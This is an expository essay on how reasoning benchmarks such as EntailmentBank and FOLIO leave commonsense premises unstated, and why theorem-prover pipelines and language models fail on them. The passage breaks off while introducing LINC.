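# Unstated commonsense rules in reasoning benchmarks, and how language models fail to supply them

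## What a reasoning problem leaves unsaid

Reasoning benchmarks are sets of problems with marked answers, which researchers use to measure how well a computer program draws conclusions from information. In recent years they have mostly tested large language models, such as GPT or Claude, which learn to produce text from very large samples of it. A typical problem gives a few sentences, called premises, and asks whether another sentence follows from them. Many problems omit a general fact or rule that the marked answer depends on, such as that Paris is in France or that people age one year per year, because whoever wrote the problem took it for granted. An *unstated rule* is any fact or rule omitted in this way.

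Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give a very small example: Tom is thin, so Tom is not overweight. Most readers accept this at once. In first-order logic, a formal language of objects, properties, relations, "all" and "some", it becomes:

Premise: Thin(tom)
Query: ¬Overweight(tom)

The sign ¬ means "not". A logic solver, a program that decides whether a formal conclusion follows from formal premises, looks for a proof of the query and for a proof of its opposite. Here it finds neither and returns "unknown". To the solver, Thin and Overweight are bare labels. Carpenter and Pianist would do as well, and plenty of carpenters play the piano. One more line changes the result:

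∀x (Thin(x) → ¬Overweight(x))

In words, for every x, if x is thin then x is not overweight. The solver completes the proof in two steps by substituting Tom for x and combining the result with the premise.

### Two standards of entailment

The solver tests for *formal entailment*, in which the conclusion follows from the logical form of the stated sentences alone. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", because the inference holds for any two adjectives. More exactly, premises formally entail a conclusion if no assignment of meanings to the non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. In the thin Tom problem, the carpenter who plays the piano is an assignment that makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so the premises do not formally entail the conclusion.

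Most readers apply another standard, *natural-language entailment*, under which a conclusion follows if a person who reads the premises would infer that it is most likely true. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats this wording as the standard definition. It grew out of a competition whose first results appear in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). The organisers gave systems pairs of short texts, mostly news, and asked whether the first entailed the second. They wanted the task to serve applications such as question answering, where someone who asks what Peugeot manufactures will be content with a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's car factory. So they told their annotators to mark a pair True if the inference was very probable, even if not certain. One text described a shootout in May 1993 that killed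 a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The organisers conceded that he could in theory have been wounded and died months later, but they kept the label True.

This standard excludes some logical entailments, so it is not quite right to call it strictly looser than the logical one, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, give the example of a theorem that follows from simple axioms only by a long and abstruse proof, which no ordinary reader would infer. They also want to change "would infer" to "would be justified in inferring", since people often infer badly. Arkoudas and Batzoglou have the same worry about labels based on what annotators perceive, which they call "entailment by democracy". A model could score well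 on such labels by copying common fallacies.

The standard is loose but fairly stable in practice. Johan Bos and Katja Markert entered the 2005 competition, and when one of them relabeled all 800 test pairs, the new labels matched the official ones on 95.25% of them. But readers drew on all their background knowledge to reach these labels, so a solver can reach the same answers by formal proof only if someone writes that knowledge down.

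### Translating first and proving afterwards

The usual way to apply a solver to ordinary sentences has two stages. In the simplest version, which *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) describes, a language model translates the problem into a set of formal premises S and a query c, and a solver then tests whether S entails c or ¬c. This is appealing because the model handles the language while every step of the deduction can be checked mechanically. If S entails neither, the pipeline reaches no answer, as in the thin Tom example.

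It was clear that proofs often fail for lack of unstated knowledge well before language models took over translating text into logic. Bos and Markert's system, in the PASCAL proceedings, used a grammar-based parser and could search for proofs on 774 of the 800 pairs. It found 30 proofs, 23 of them for pairs that annotators had marked as entailments, although about half of all pairs in the dataset were marked that way. Critics blamed poor translation. Bos (2014), in *Is there a place for logic in recognizing textual entailment?*, blamed missing background knowledge, and he had some evidence. A later version of the system found 61 proofs in 3,200 pairs, 54 of them correct. With rules drawn from WordNet, a database of word meanings, it found 12 more, and rules learned from pairs already marked as entailments gave 52 more, 46 of them correct. The translator had not changed, so missing knowledge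 must have blocked those proofs. The case is weaker for the many entailments that still had no proof, because Bos had no reference translations to check his own against.

A proof can also fail when no knowledge is missing, because a language model translating the problem into logic may write "ash" in one premise and "ashCloud" in the next. Lee and colleagues found that provers using language models' translations confirm only a few percent of the science explanations in the EntailmentBank dataset.

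When a solver returns "unknown", a system can also search for the missing premises. The method in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) begins with the stated premises and an empty set of commonsense propositions. If the solver can prove neither the query nor its negation, and the language model cannot settle the query either, the algorithm adds a proposition that the model scores as likely common sense and tries again. Finding a plausible missing premise that would make a conclusion follow is called *abduction*. People differ over what is plausible, so *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* samples many sets of missing premises, each representing one person's beliefs.

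### Four kinds of gap

Some unstated rules come from word meanings. One of Bos's pairs has the text "Lennon was murdered by Mark David Chapman" and the hypothesis that Chapman killed Lennon. The missing rule, that every murder is a killing, has no exceptions, and a good dictionary database contains it.

Other gaps concern **facts about the world**. In an example from Korman and colleagues, readers go from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France". To do this they have to know that Paris is in France, a fact that word definitions don't include. Someone who thought Paris was in Italy would understand the premise but not draw the conclusion.

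A **default rule** normally holds but has exceptions. In another of Bos's pairs, the authorities say that a woman named Monica Meadows is in stable condition, and the marked conclusion is that she is. The proof needs a rule that what the authorities say is true. Bos observes that such rules work for most newspaper sentences but fail when the speaker is a liar.

Finally, some unstated rules are **conventions of the exercise**. In the 2005 data, "Yasir Arafat has agreed to appoint a longtime loyalist as interior minister" is labelled as entailing that Arafat nominated one. Bos and Markert thought this label was strictly wrong, because agreeing to do something is not yet doing it. But the annotators' instructions in the PASCAL proceedings were to ignore tense, which makes the label defensible. A reader could not have inferred this rule from knowing English or Palestinian politics. The school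 arithmetic problems in GSM8K also depend on conventions, but different ones.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The rule that rain wets the streets can be read as a plain fact about the world, or as a default with exceptions such as covered arcades.

Default rules cause the most trouble for a solver, because adding one can be a mistake that comes to light only later. The stock example is that birds fly:

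Bird(tweety)
∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))

From these the solver proves that Tweety flies. Suppose the problem goes on to mention that Tweety is a penguin, and someone supplies the further rule that penguins do not fly:

Penguin(tweety)
∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x))

In classical logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion, so the old proof still stands. The solver can now prove both that Tweety flies and that he does not, and because anything follows from a contradiction, it can prove any other statement too. The rule about birds must be removed or changed. Rewriting it as "birds that are not penguins fly" removes the contradiction, but a solver told only that Tweety is a bird cannot prove that he is not a penguin. It therefore returns "unknown" when asked whether he flies, even if he is an ordinary bird.

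People easily conclude that Tweety the bird flies, then drop the conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Korman and colleagues point out that natural-language entailment is *nonmonotonic*, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. Bos and Markert's system handled this crudely. When it detected a contradiction between its background knowledge and the text, it tried the proof without any of that knowledge. Newer abductive methods have the same problem. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* counts a proposition as common sense if a language model judges it true without any context, so "birds fly" can easily pass even when the context mentions a penguin.

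### Is anything really missing?

Logicians have long called an argument with one or more unstated premises an *enthymeme*. Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020), in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, give the example "Jerry is a mouse. Therefore, Jerry is afraid of cats." Adding the missing conditional repairs such an argument. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) illustrates this with r for a forecast of rain and u for the advice to take an umbrella. The forecast r alone does not yield u, but r together with r → u does.

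Some philosophers hold that all everyday reasoning is deductive. Musgrave (1999), in *How To Do Without Inductive Logic*, argues that only deductively valid arguments are valid, and he reads apparently inductive arguments as deductions with unstated premises. Leo Groarke similarly proposed treating arguments in ordinary language as attempts at deduction. Arkoudas and Batzoglou do not fully accept either position, but they offer a good example in support of both. A textbook asks for the roots of a quadratic equation, and the answer is 2 and 5. The question does not formally entail that answer, because it omits the definition of a root and the quadratic formula for brevity, but nobody would deny that a student who solves it is reasoning deductively.

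The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars rejected this picture. He called it a "received dogma" that "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" is an enthymeme. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, gives the example of inferring from "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" that Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh. The content of "west" and "east" makes the inference good, and Brandom, following Sellars, calls it a *material inference*. Being ready to draw it is part of having the two concepts, and the speaker needs no hidden premise about directions. Brandom also argues that material goodness is the more basic notion. An inference is good in virtue of its form if it is materially good and stays so whenever its non-logical words are replaced with others. Corfield, in *Brandom and material inference*, applies this test to the compass example and shows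 that the inference fails when "older" replaces "east" and "larger" replaces "west". Formal goodness can therefore be defined in terms of material goodness, but Brandom sees no way to do the reverse.

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise bears on this dispute. Carroll used a triangle from Euclid, but the same argument applies to Tom. Suppose the tortoise accepts that Tom is thin, and that if Tom is thin then he is not overweight, but does not conclude that Tom is not overweight. Achilles asks him to accept also that if both statements are true, then Tom is not overweight. The tortoise accepts this third premise but still does not draw the conclusion. He asks for a fourth, saying that if the first three are true, the conclusion holds. This can continue forever, because no added premise makes him draw the conclusion. At some point a reasoner must infer "B" from "A"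 and "if A then B" without another premise. A solver never gets stuck this way because that step is part of its program rather than a premise.

This removes one reason for siding with Musgrave, the thought that a rule must be stated before anyone can properly reason by it. If some rules work unstated, Sellars can ask why the rule about rain and streets should not be one of them. Musgrave can still reply that a few rules of logic are rules to follow and that everything else is a premise.

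A more practical objection comes from the study of everyday argument. Govier stresses in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that any argument, even "Tom is thin, so Tom is a dentist", becomes valid if one adds "if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion". If gaps are always filled, the only fault left to find in an inference is a false premise, and each gap can be filled in indefinitely many ways. Govier tries to complete two short arguments from a history of science without this trick and gives up after adding five premises, still unsure that they suffice. Godden (2005), in *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, would allow such rebuilding only where the arguer is, or ought to be, aiming at deductive proof. In a benchmark, a completed proof is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a language model free to add any premise can turn every "unknown" into a "true". The added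 premise needs a justification independent of the proof it completes.

### What an answer can show

Whichever side is right about Tom, the solver needs the extra line, and a person marking answers needs to know what a wrong one indicates. Suppose a language model outputs "unknown" for the problem about the Algerians in Paris, where the marked answer is "follows". The model may lack the fact that Paris is in France, which a direct question would reveal. Or it may answer that question correctly but fail to use the fact here, in which case adding it to the premises should correct the answer. If the answer is still wrong when every premise is stated, the error is in the deduction. It is also possible that the model made no error, since "unknown" is correct by the formal standard and the wording of the task may have suggested that standard. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between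 these cases.

Right answers are no easier to interpret, because a system can reach them through a *shortcut*, a surface feature that predicts the marked answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. The 2005 competition already had one. Besides their theorem prover, Bos and Markert tried a method that only counted how many of the hypothesis's words occurred in the text, giving rare words more weight. It scored 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the full system, including the prover's results, scored 56.25%. Almost complete overlap in the test set was also a sign that the answer was False, because the set contained many such pairs that were deliberately misleading.

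For language models, the more likely shortcut is to judge an inference by whether its content is believable. Abe (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, cites earlier findings that models tend to accept inferences with believable content and reject those that conflict with common sense, regardless of their form. Sellars listed, but rejected, a similar account of material inference, in which trains of thought are really "activated associations which mimic inference". Problems with unstated rules are especially vulnerable to this shortcut because their intended conclusions are so often true regardless of the premises. A model can label "Mark David Chapman killed Lennon" as following without using the premise, and a benchmark that checks only final answers, a practice Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to, would give it full credit.

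## EntailmentBank: science explanations that a theorem prover cannot prove

A benchmark can make shortcuts harder by asking for the reasoning as well as the answer. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 school science questions. The reasoning behind each correct answer is written out as an *entailment tree*. The leaves of the tree are known facts, such as "ash blocks sunlight". Two or more facts combine into an intermediate conclusion, which combines with further facts, until the last step reaches a single statement that expresses the question and its answer.

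When researchers translate the steps of EntailmentBank's trees into first-order logic, a theorem prover proves very few of them, even though the trees look like proofs. Some steps fail because of the translation and others because they depend on facts that nobody wrote down, and it is hard to tell how many fail for each reason.

### Building the trees

Dalvi and colleagues picked their questions at random from ARC, a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Three graduate and undergraduate students built the trees with a drag-and-drop tool, which showed them a shortlist of facts for each question from WorldTree, an older collection of science and general knowledge. They usually started with the leaves and worked towards the answer, and they could write a fact themselves if the shortlist lacked it. A different annotator then reviewed each step. Each tree took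 about 20 minutes, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours.

The trees contain 5,881 steps in all. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the longest have 17. A typical step draws one conclusion from two facts.

The annotators used the standard of natural-language entailment, so each step's conclusion had to be one that "a person would typically infer". Each step also had to make a single inference, such as applying one rule or joining two facts. The trees had to be explicit, with the informal goal of including everything a young child would need to know to answer the question. These instructions conflict slightly over what can be left unstated, because a typical adult supplies much that a young child could not.

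Dalvi and colleagues sorted 100 randomly chosen steps into six types. Lee and colleagues report the shares below, which add up to 101%.

| Type of inference | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 42% | Reflective objects reflect light, and a mirror is a reflective object, so a mirror reflects light. |
| Inference from a rule | 33% | Similar species may share an ancestor, and rhinoceroses and horses are similar, so they might share one. |
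| Further specification or conjunction | 15% | Animals need warmth as winter comes, and thick fur keeps them warm, so thick fur can keep them warm as winter comes. |
| Property inheritance | 4% | An animal's shell is usually hard, and hard things can protect, so the shell can protect. |
| Inferring a class from properties | 4% | A compound consists of two or more chemically combined elements, and so does sodium chloride, so it is a compound. |
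| Sequential inference | 3% | Genetic information goes from DNA to RNA and then from RNA to proteins, so it flows from DNA to RNA to proteins. |

Lee and colleagues classify substitution, inference from a rule and sequential inference as deductive, and the other three types as inductive. By this classification, 78% of the sampled steps are deductive. But the labels describe only the pattern of a step, and nobody had checked that its premises were sufficient, so a step labelled deductive may still be unprovable. The mirror step is easy to write in logic as two general rules chained together. However, words such as "may" and "usually" have no direct counterpart in first-order logic.

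### A step that lacks a premise

Lee and colleagues give this example of an inductive step:

Premise 1: Hunting is a kind of method for obtaining food.
Premise 2: Animals require food for survival.
Conclusion: Some animals must hunt to survive.

They file it under inferring a class from properties, which fits rather poorly, since the conclusion does not put anything into a class. Most readers would accept the step all the same. A reasonable translation is:

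FoodMethod(hunting)
∀x (Animal(x) → NeedsFood(x))
Query: ∃x (Animal(x) ∧ MustUse(x, hunting))

Here ∃x means "there is at least one x such that", and ∧ means "and". A prover cannot derive the query, and the translation is not the cause. In a world where every animal that hunts could live on grass instead, hunting would still be a method for obtaining food and animals would still need food, but no animal would have to hunt. The premises would be true and the conclusion false, so the premises do not formally entail the conclusion. They also do not guarantee that any animals exist.

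The missing fact is that some animals have no other way to get food:

∃x (Animal(x) ∧ OnlyMethod(x, hunting))

The prover also needs a rule that connects this fact with the word "must", because MustUse is a bare label to it:

∀x ∀m (NeedsFood(x) ∧ FoodMethod(m) ∧ OnlyMethod(x, m) → MustUse(x, m))

In words, anything that needs food and has only one method of getting it must use that method. We can now prove that at least one animal must hunt. By the added fact, there is an animal whose only method of getting food is hunting. This animal needs food (premise 2), and hunting is a method of getting it (premise 1), so by the rule the animal must hunt.

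The rule about "must" is part of the word's meaning, and hardly anyone would dispute it. The added fact, which is about the world, supplies almost all of the conclusion, because anyone who knows that some animals can get food only by hunting already knows, more or less, that some animals must hunt. Readers who accept the step may therefore be relying more on what they know about lions than on the two premises. Human annotators, like language models, can take the shortcut of judging an inference by whether its conclusion is believable.

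### Running the steps through a prover

Lee and colleagues tested how many steps can be proved after translation into first-order logic. They split the trees into single steps, 408 of them in the test set, and had various programs translate each sentence. Vampire, one of the fastest automatic theorem provers, then tried to prove each conclusion from its premises. The *entailment-preserving rate* is the share of steps for which it succeeds. This measure needs no reference translation, so a program may choose any names and any logical structure, as long as the conclusion can be proved from the premises.

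Contradictory premises prove any conclusion, so a translator could score well by writing nonsense. Lee and colleagues therefore count a proof only if the conclusion contains no predicate or constant that is absent from the premises, and the proof uses every premise. Under the second condition, a sound step that includes a superfluous premise counts as a failure, however good the translation is.

These are the results on EntailmentBank:

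| Translator | One translation per sentence | Any combination of 16 per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three classic parsers | 0.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| LogicLLaMA | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| T5 before special training | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| T5 after special training | 7.4% | 32.8% |

The classic parsers analyse a sentence's grammar or meaning and convert the analysis into logic by fixed rules, so they produce only one translation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are OpenAI models from 2024. LogicLLaMA is a language model trained on sentences paired with formulas, and T5 is a much smaller one that Lee and colleagues first trained on similar pairs. For the last column, each translator produced 16 versions of every sentence, and a step counted as a success if any combination of versions gave a proof. A step with two premises and a conclusion has 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096,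 combinations.

The special training used feedback from the prover. T5 wrote several translations of each sentence in the training set, and each translation got one point for every successful combination it was part of. A translation with a syntax error scored −1. Training then made the higher-scoring translations more probable, and Lee and colleagues repeated the cycle five times.

GPT-4o's 2.9% is weak evidence about how well it can formalize an argument. Each prompt contained a single sentence and an instruction to use "a common set of predicates", but not the other sentences that the formula had to fit. A human logician would struggle under the same conditions. Including the other sentences might not have solved the problem, however. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models use inconsistent names even when they translate the premises and conclusion together.

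### Mismatched names and absent premises

A prover may be unable to combine two formulas even when each is a fair translation. The formulas may use different names, such as "ash" and "ashCloud", or different numbers of arguments. For example, one may use block(sunlight) to say that sunlight is blocked, while another uses block(x, sunlight) to say that x blocks it. A prover treats these as unrelated predicates. Before its special training, T5 wrote the predicate CausesCycles with two arguments ten times and with three arguments four times, but afterwards it always used two.

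The hunting step, by contrast, fails because it lacks a premise. Choosing different names for the formulas' symbols cannot supply that premise as long as the formulas stay faithful to the sentences.

The gains from training are good evidence that naming causes part of the failure. With 16 translations per sentence, the share of test steps that Vampire could prove from the same premises rose from 15.4% to 32.8%, or by about 70 steps. If the new translations are faithful, those steps already had all the premises they needed. During training, T5 also began using fewer different names and more consistent numbers of arguments. The single-translation results are weaker evidence, because the rise from 5.6% to 7.4% is about seven steps in one training run.

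That leaves two thirds of the steps without a proof, and Lee and colleagues' results do not show how many of them lack a premise. For some steps, the 16 translations may never have matched. Other steps may depend on a word like "usually", or include a premise that the proof doesn't use. To separate these causes, someone would have to check a careful translation of each step by hand. The entailment-preserving rate was attractive because it made such translations unnecessary. Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that first-order logic can capture every natural inference.

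There is a further difficulty, which is that a step can lack a premise under one translation and not under another. Their main example has the premises "Eruption produces ash clouds" and "Ash blocks sunlight", and the conclusion that eruption blocks sunlight. A translation that works runs roughly as follows:

(∃x Eruption(x)) → (∃y Ash(y))
(∃y Ash(y)) → Blocked(sunlight)
Query: (∃x Eruption(x)) → Blocked(sunlight)

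This says that if there is an eruption there is ash, and if there is ash then sunlight is blocked. A translation closer to the wording would be:

Produces(eruption, ash)
Blocks(ash, sunlight)
Query: Blocks(eruption, sunlight)

Now the proof needs another rule, that whatever produces something that blocks sunlight also blocks sunlight itself. This is at best a default rule, since blackout curtains block sunlight but the factory that makes them doesn't. The first translation doesn't need this rule because it omits what blocks the sunlight.

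This makes the success of the trained T5 harder to interpret. EntailmentBank contains only inferences that its annotators accepted. As Abzianidze (2023) points out in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, it has no contradictions and no cases where the conclusion fails to follow. Training on it rewarded T5 for making proofs possible and never penalized it for making a bad inference provable. A translator can raise its score by using names consistently, or by writing coarser formulas that also make bad inferences provable. The two checks on proofs would catch only some of these formulas. They may account for part of the rise to 32.8%, although the more consistent naming makes it unlikely that they account for all of it.

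### Checking explanations by hand

The closest thing to a hand check of EntailmentBank is an audit of WorldTree, the source of most of EntailmentBank's facts. WorldTree's own explanations are sets of facts without marked steps. For *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas, 2021), researchers in language processing and semantics translated a sample of these explanations into logic by hand and judged whether the answers followed.

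The annotators found 38.8% of the WorldTree explanations valid, although about two thirds of these contained an unnecessary premise. Another 38.8% were invalid but would become valid with one plausible addition. A further 6.1% contained a logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all", and in the remaining 16.3% the annotators could find neither a simple error nor an obvious repair. These shares are approximate, since two annotators agreed on the category for only 70% of the WorldTree explanations that both judged.

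One of their examples is a question about which trait of a bean plant is *not* affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is inherited, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. The answer does not follow, because the environment might affect inherited characteristics too. Valentino and colleagues charitably read the last fact as saying that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. The proof still fails, because the question is about *changes in* the environment, and nothing in the explanation connects those with the environment itself. Few human readers would notice that the proof needs another premise, that whatever a change in the environment affects, the environment affects.

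Automatic translation does much worse on the same kind of material. Quan, Valentino and colleagues had language models translate WorldTree explanations for a theorem prover in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) and *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025). In the 2025 tests, the prover initially confirmed between 0% and 9% of the explanations, depending on the model and the method, whereas people working carefully had found nearly 39% valid. The gap of at least 30 points gives a rough idea of how many valid explanations automatic translation and proof search lose. But people still judged 61% invalid, most often because a premise was missing.

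So both causes matter, at least in WorldTree, and missing premises probably matter more than the naming problem alone would suggest. These percentages may not hold for EntailmentBank. Its annotators broke the reasoning into small steps and added facts they found missing, so its trees may well be more complete.

The audit's results also depend on how strict the test of validity is. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers never had a clear test of when a step in an entailment tree is valid, and that earlier labels were inconsistent as a result. They propose a scale from 1 to 5 for whether the premises together give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. Before scoring a step, annotators rate each premise for relevance and redundancy and, in the science questions, for truth. A step can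 still score 4 if it omits minor information that an ordinary reader would not miss. This standard is more forgiving than formal logic, but stricter than asking people whether the reasoning seems all right.

The annotators rated roughly 1,000 steps and gave only 27% of them a 4 or 5. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had generated these steps, some of which argued for wrong answers, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of EntailmentBank itself. One step concludes that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that the canyon has become wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. The annotators gave it 2 out of 5, partly because none of the premises connects erosion with the widening. The hunting step has a similar gap, since its premises are that hunting is one way to get food and its conclusion is that some animals have no choice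 but to hunt.

These gaps can pass from the dataset into systems trained on it. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, trained a program to judge whether a step is valid, using the steps in EntailmentBank's human-written trees as its valid examples. They recognized that these proofs show "considerable fuzziness and ambiguity". A program trained this way learns to accept what the annotators accepted, including any step that works only because readers fill in what is missing. The trees would not expose the gap either, since they record which sentences lead to a conclusion but not how they do so, as Abzianidze notes.

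### Writing the missing premise

A language model might be able to write the missing premises. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this on EntailmentBank in *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*. They removed one premise from a tree, or from part of one, and asked a system to recover it from the remaining premises and the final conclusion.

Their main system drew new conclusions from the premises it had and also worked backwards from the goal, proposing further premises that would make a given conclusion follow. It then checked that the conclusion could be derived from each proposed premise. With these checks, the system recovered 14% of the missing premises, and human raters judged 72.5% of the sampled steps valid. Without them, it recovered 39%, but the raters judged only 40.4% of the sampled steps valid.

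A simpler model that guessed the missing premise directly, without building a proof, did best and recovered 56%. It still recovered 32% when Sprague and colleagues hid the goal, even though it should be impossible to tell which premise is missing without knowing the conclusion. The model had learned regularities in how EntailmentBank's trees fit together, such as which keywords tend to be missing from an incomplete set of premises. More than half of its apparent success could have come from this shortcut. On a new set of 100 trees about everyday norms, where the test examples were less like the training data, the direct model recovered 21% and the main system 2%.

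These models were small by current standards, and their scores are mostly of historical interest. Even with larger models, Sprague and colleagues could have withheld only premises that an annotator had written, because they needed something to compare the answers with. No annotator wrote down that some animals have no other way to get food, so a system that supplied this fact for the hunting step would get no credit.

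Quan and colleagues avoided the problem by using a prover to check whether an explanation was complete. In both of their systems, a language model translates an explanation into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. If the proof fails, the model receives the step that failed and rewrites the explanation, often by adding a premise. This cycle can run up to ten times. The 2024 system raised the share of provable WorldTree explanations from 2% to 37% with GPT-4. The 2025 system raised it from 9% to 56% with GPT-4o, and from 7% to 73% with DeepSeek-V3.

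These results show that language models can often supply enough for a proof, but not how much of the gain came from adding missing premises. Each cycle also gives the model another chance to translate the sentences properly. In 2024 Quan and colleagues found that low starting rates were often due to syntax errors. In their tests, GPT-4o reached only 13% in the older system, compared with 56% in the newer one. GPT-4o presumably had the same knowledge of science in both, so much of that difference must come from better translation and more useful feedback.

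The added premises still need support. The 2025 system tries to catch false ones, such as a claim that all animals are mammals, by having the language model check words such as "all" and "some" in the formulas against its world knowledge. The system also tests whether the premises contradict each other. These precautions are sensible, but a language model still judges whether a premise is true, and it is often the same model that proposed the premise.

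### Explanations for people

One could reply that the trees were never meant to be formal proofs. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to explain answers, and they asked annotators for conclusions that a person would typically infer. People leave out what they expect their listeners to know, and an explanation that stated everything a prover needs would be tedious to read. Weir and colleagues cite evidence that people readily accept more or less incomplete explanations. By this standard, the bean plant explanation is good, and a theorem prover is the wrong way to test it.

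The reply is right about formal proof, since a prover's failure on one of these steps does not by itself show that the step is wrong or that a language model which accepts it cannot reason. But it does not defend every gap as well, because Dalvi and colleagues did not aim only for explanations that readers would find satisfying. They separated deriving an answer from choosing which parts to show a user, and said that EntailmentBank was about the derivation. They also wanted each tree to include what a young child would need to know. Even a child would probably take the rule about changes in the environment for granted, but the fact missing from the hunting step is less obvious. A child who has heard only that animals need food, and that hunting is one way to get it, could reasonably ask why they don't all eat grass.

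## FOLIO: unstated facts in problems that come with a formal translation

The gaps in EntailmentBank are not surprising, because no theorem prover checked its annotators' work. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) contains 487 short stories, each with several premises and about three conclusions to judge, and pairs every sentence with a formula in first-order logic. A prover checked whether the formulas gave the marked answers. This check can expose a missing fact when the marked answer is "true" or "false", but not when it is "unknown". Later checks suggest that few gaps remain in the "true" and "false" cases.

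### Writing and labelling the stories

Computer science students and researchers spent 980 hours on FOLIO. For 304 of the stories, they opened random Wikipedia pages for ideas and wrote the premises from scratch. The other 183 began as abstract templates, made by chaining valid syllogisms with statements such as "All M are P". Annotators then replaced the letters with real-life categories.

The label is "true" if the premises formally entail the conclusion, "false" if they entail its negation, and "unknown" if they entail neither. Reviewers looked for common knowledge that a proof needed and added it as extra premises. These premises often stated a property of a relation, such as the transitivity of "located in". Without that premise, a prover cannot derive that a museum located in Paris is located in France, even when given that Paris is located in France.

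FOLIO applies the formal standard to ordinary English about ordinary things. Computer science students who knew first-order logic got 96% of the test answers right, while high school and community college students got 62%. Much of this gap may come from the length of the proofs, since the template stories usually need five to eight premises. Some of the untrained students may also have answered by the everyday standard.

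### Two stories that pull in opposite directions

One Wikipedia story is about moths. These are the premises that matter for one of its conclusions, that the moth *Cerura vinula* does not have thin antennae:

∀x (Moth(x) → ¬Butterfly(x))
∀x (Butterfly(x) → ThinAntennae(x))
Moth(cerura)
Query: ¬ThinAntennae(cerura)

The marked answer is "unknown", because the premises leave open whether moths have thin antennae too. GPT-4 answered "true". It may have made an error in logic, moving from "butterflies have thin antennae" to "only butterflies do". But moths often have thick, feathery antennae, and a reader who knows this might add a rule:

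∀x (Moth(x) → ¬ThinAntennae(x))

Now the conclusion follows, and the reader's answer is wrong by the official label. The answer "true" does not reveal which of these happened.

Unstated facts are less likely to make a label wrong when the label is "true" or "false". If a reader adds true facts to a problem marked "true", the conclusion can still be proved, because extra premises never invalidate a proof. But a problem is marked "unknown" because there is no proof either way, so a single added fact can make the label wrong by making a proof possible.

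A reader might therefore decide to add nothing. This fails on another story, which concerns employees and someone called James. Its relevant premises are:

∀x (Employee(x) ∧ GoodAtTime(x) → Efficient(x))
∀x (Employee(x) ∧ Efficient(x) → PerformsBetter(x))
∀x (Employee(x) ∧ PerformsBetter(x) → MoreChances(x))
¬MoreChances(james)
Query: ExercisesWeekly(james) ∧ GoodAtTime(james)

In words, employees who manage their time well are efficient, efficient employees perform better than others, and employees who perform better have more chances of promotion. James does not have more chances. The query, that he exercises every week and is good at time management, is marked "false". Schoelkopf and colleagues explain that James does not perform better, so he is not efficient, so he is not good at time management. Each step needs the fact Employee(james), which the story never states, so James could be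 a retired man who exercises every week and manages his time well.

GPT-4 answered "unknown", which is correct by the formal standard but doesn't match the label. A prover would have caught the gap if the official formulas had kept the word "employee", as the translation above does. They probably omit it because the story began as a template, in which one letter stands for everyone who is good at time management. The word "employees" would have come in only with the English wording.

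Most readers would assume, by a convention of the exercise, that James is an employee, since the story would otherwise have no reason to mention him. To get both marked answers, a reader has to supply this unstated fact but leave out a fact about moths, and the wording of the task does not distinguish the two cases.

Schoelkopf and colleagues attributed about 5% of GPT-4's wrong answers to shortcuts through common sense and about 90% to faulty or incomplete reasoning. Such a division can be uncertain, as the moth story shows.

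### LINC and the errors of translation

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used FOLIO to compare two ways of getting answers from a language model. The first, also called LINC, is a translate-then-prove pipeline that uses the theorem prover Prover9. The second is *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps in English before answering. Both ran ten times on each problem and took the most common answer, a method known as *self-consistency* when used with chain of thought.

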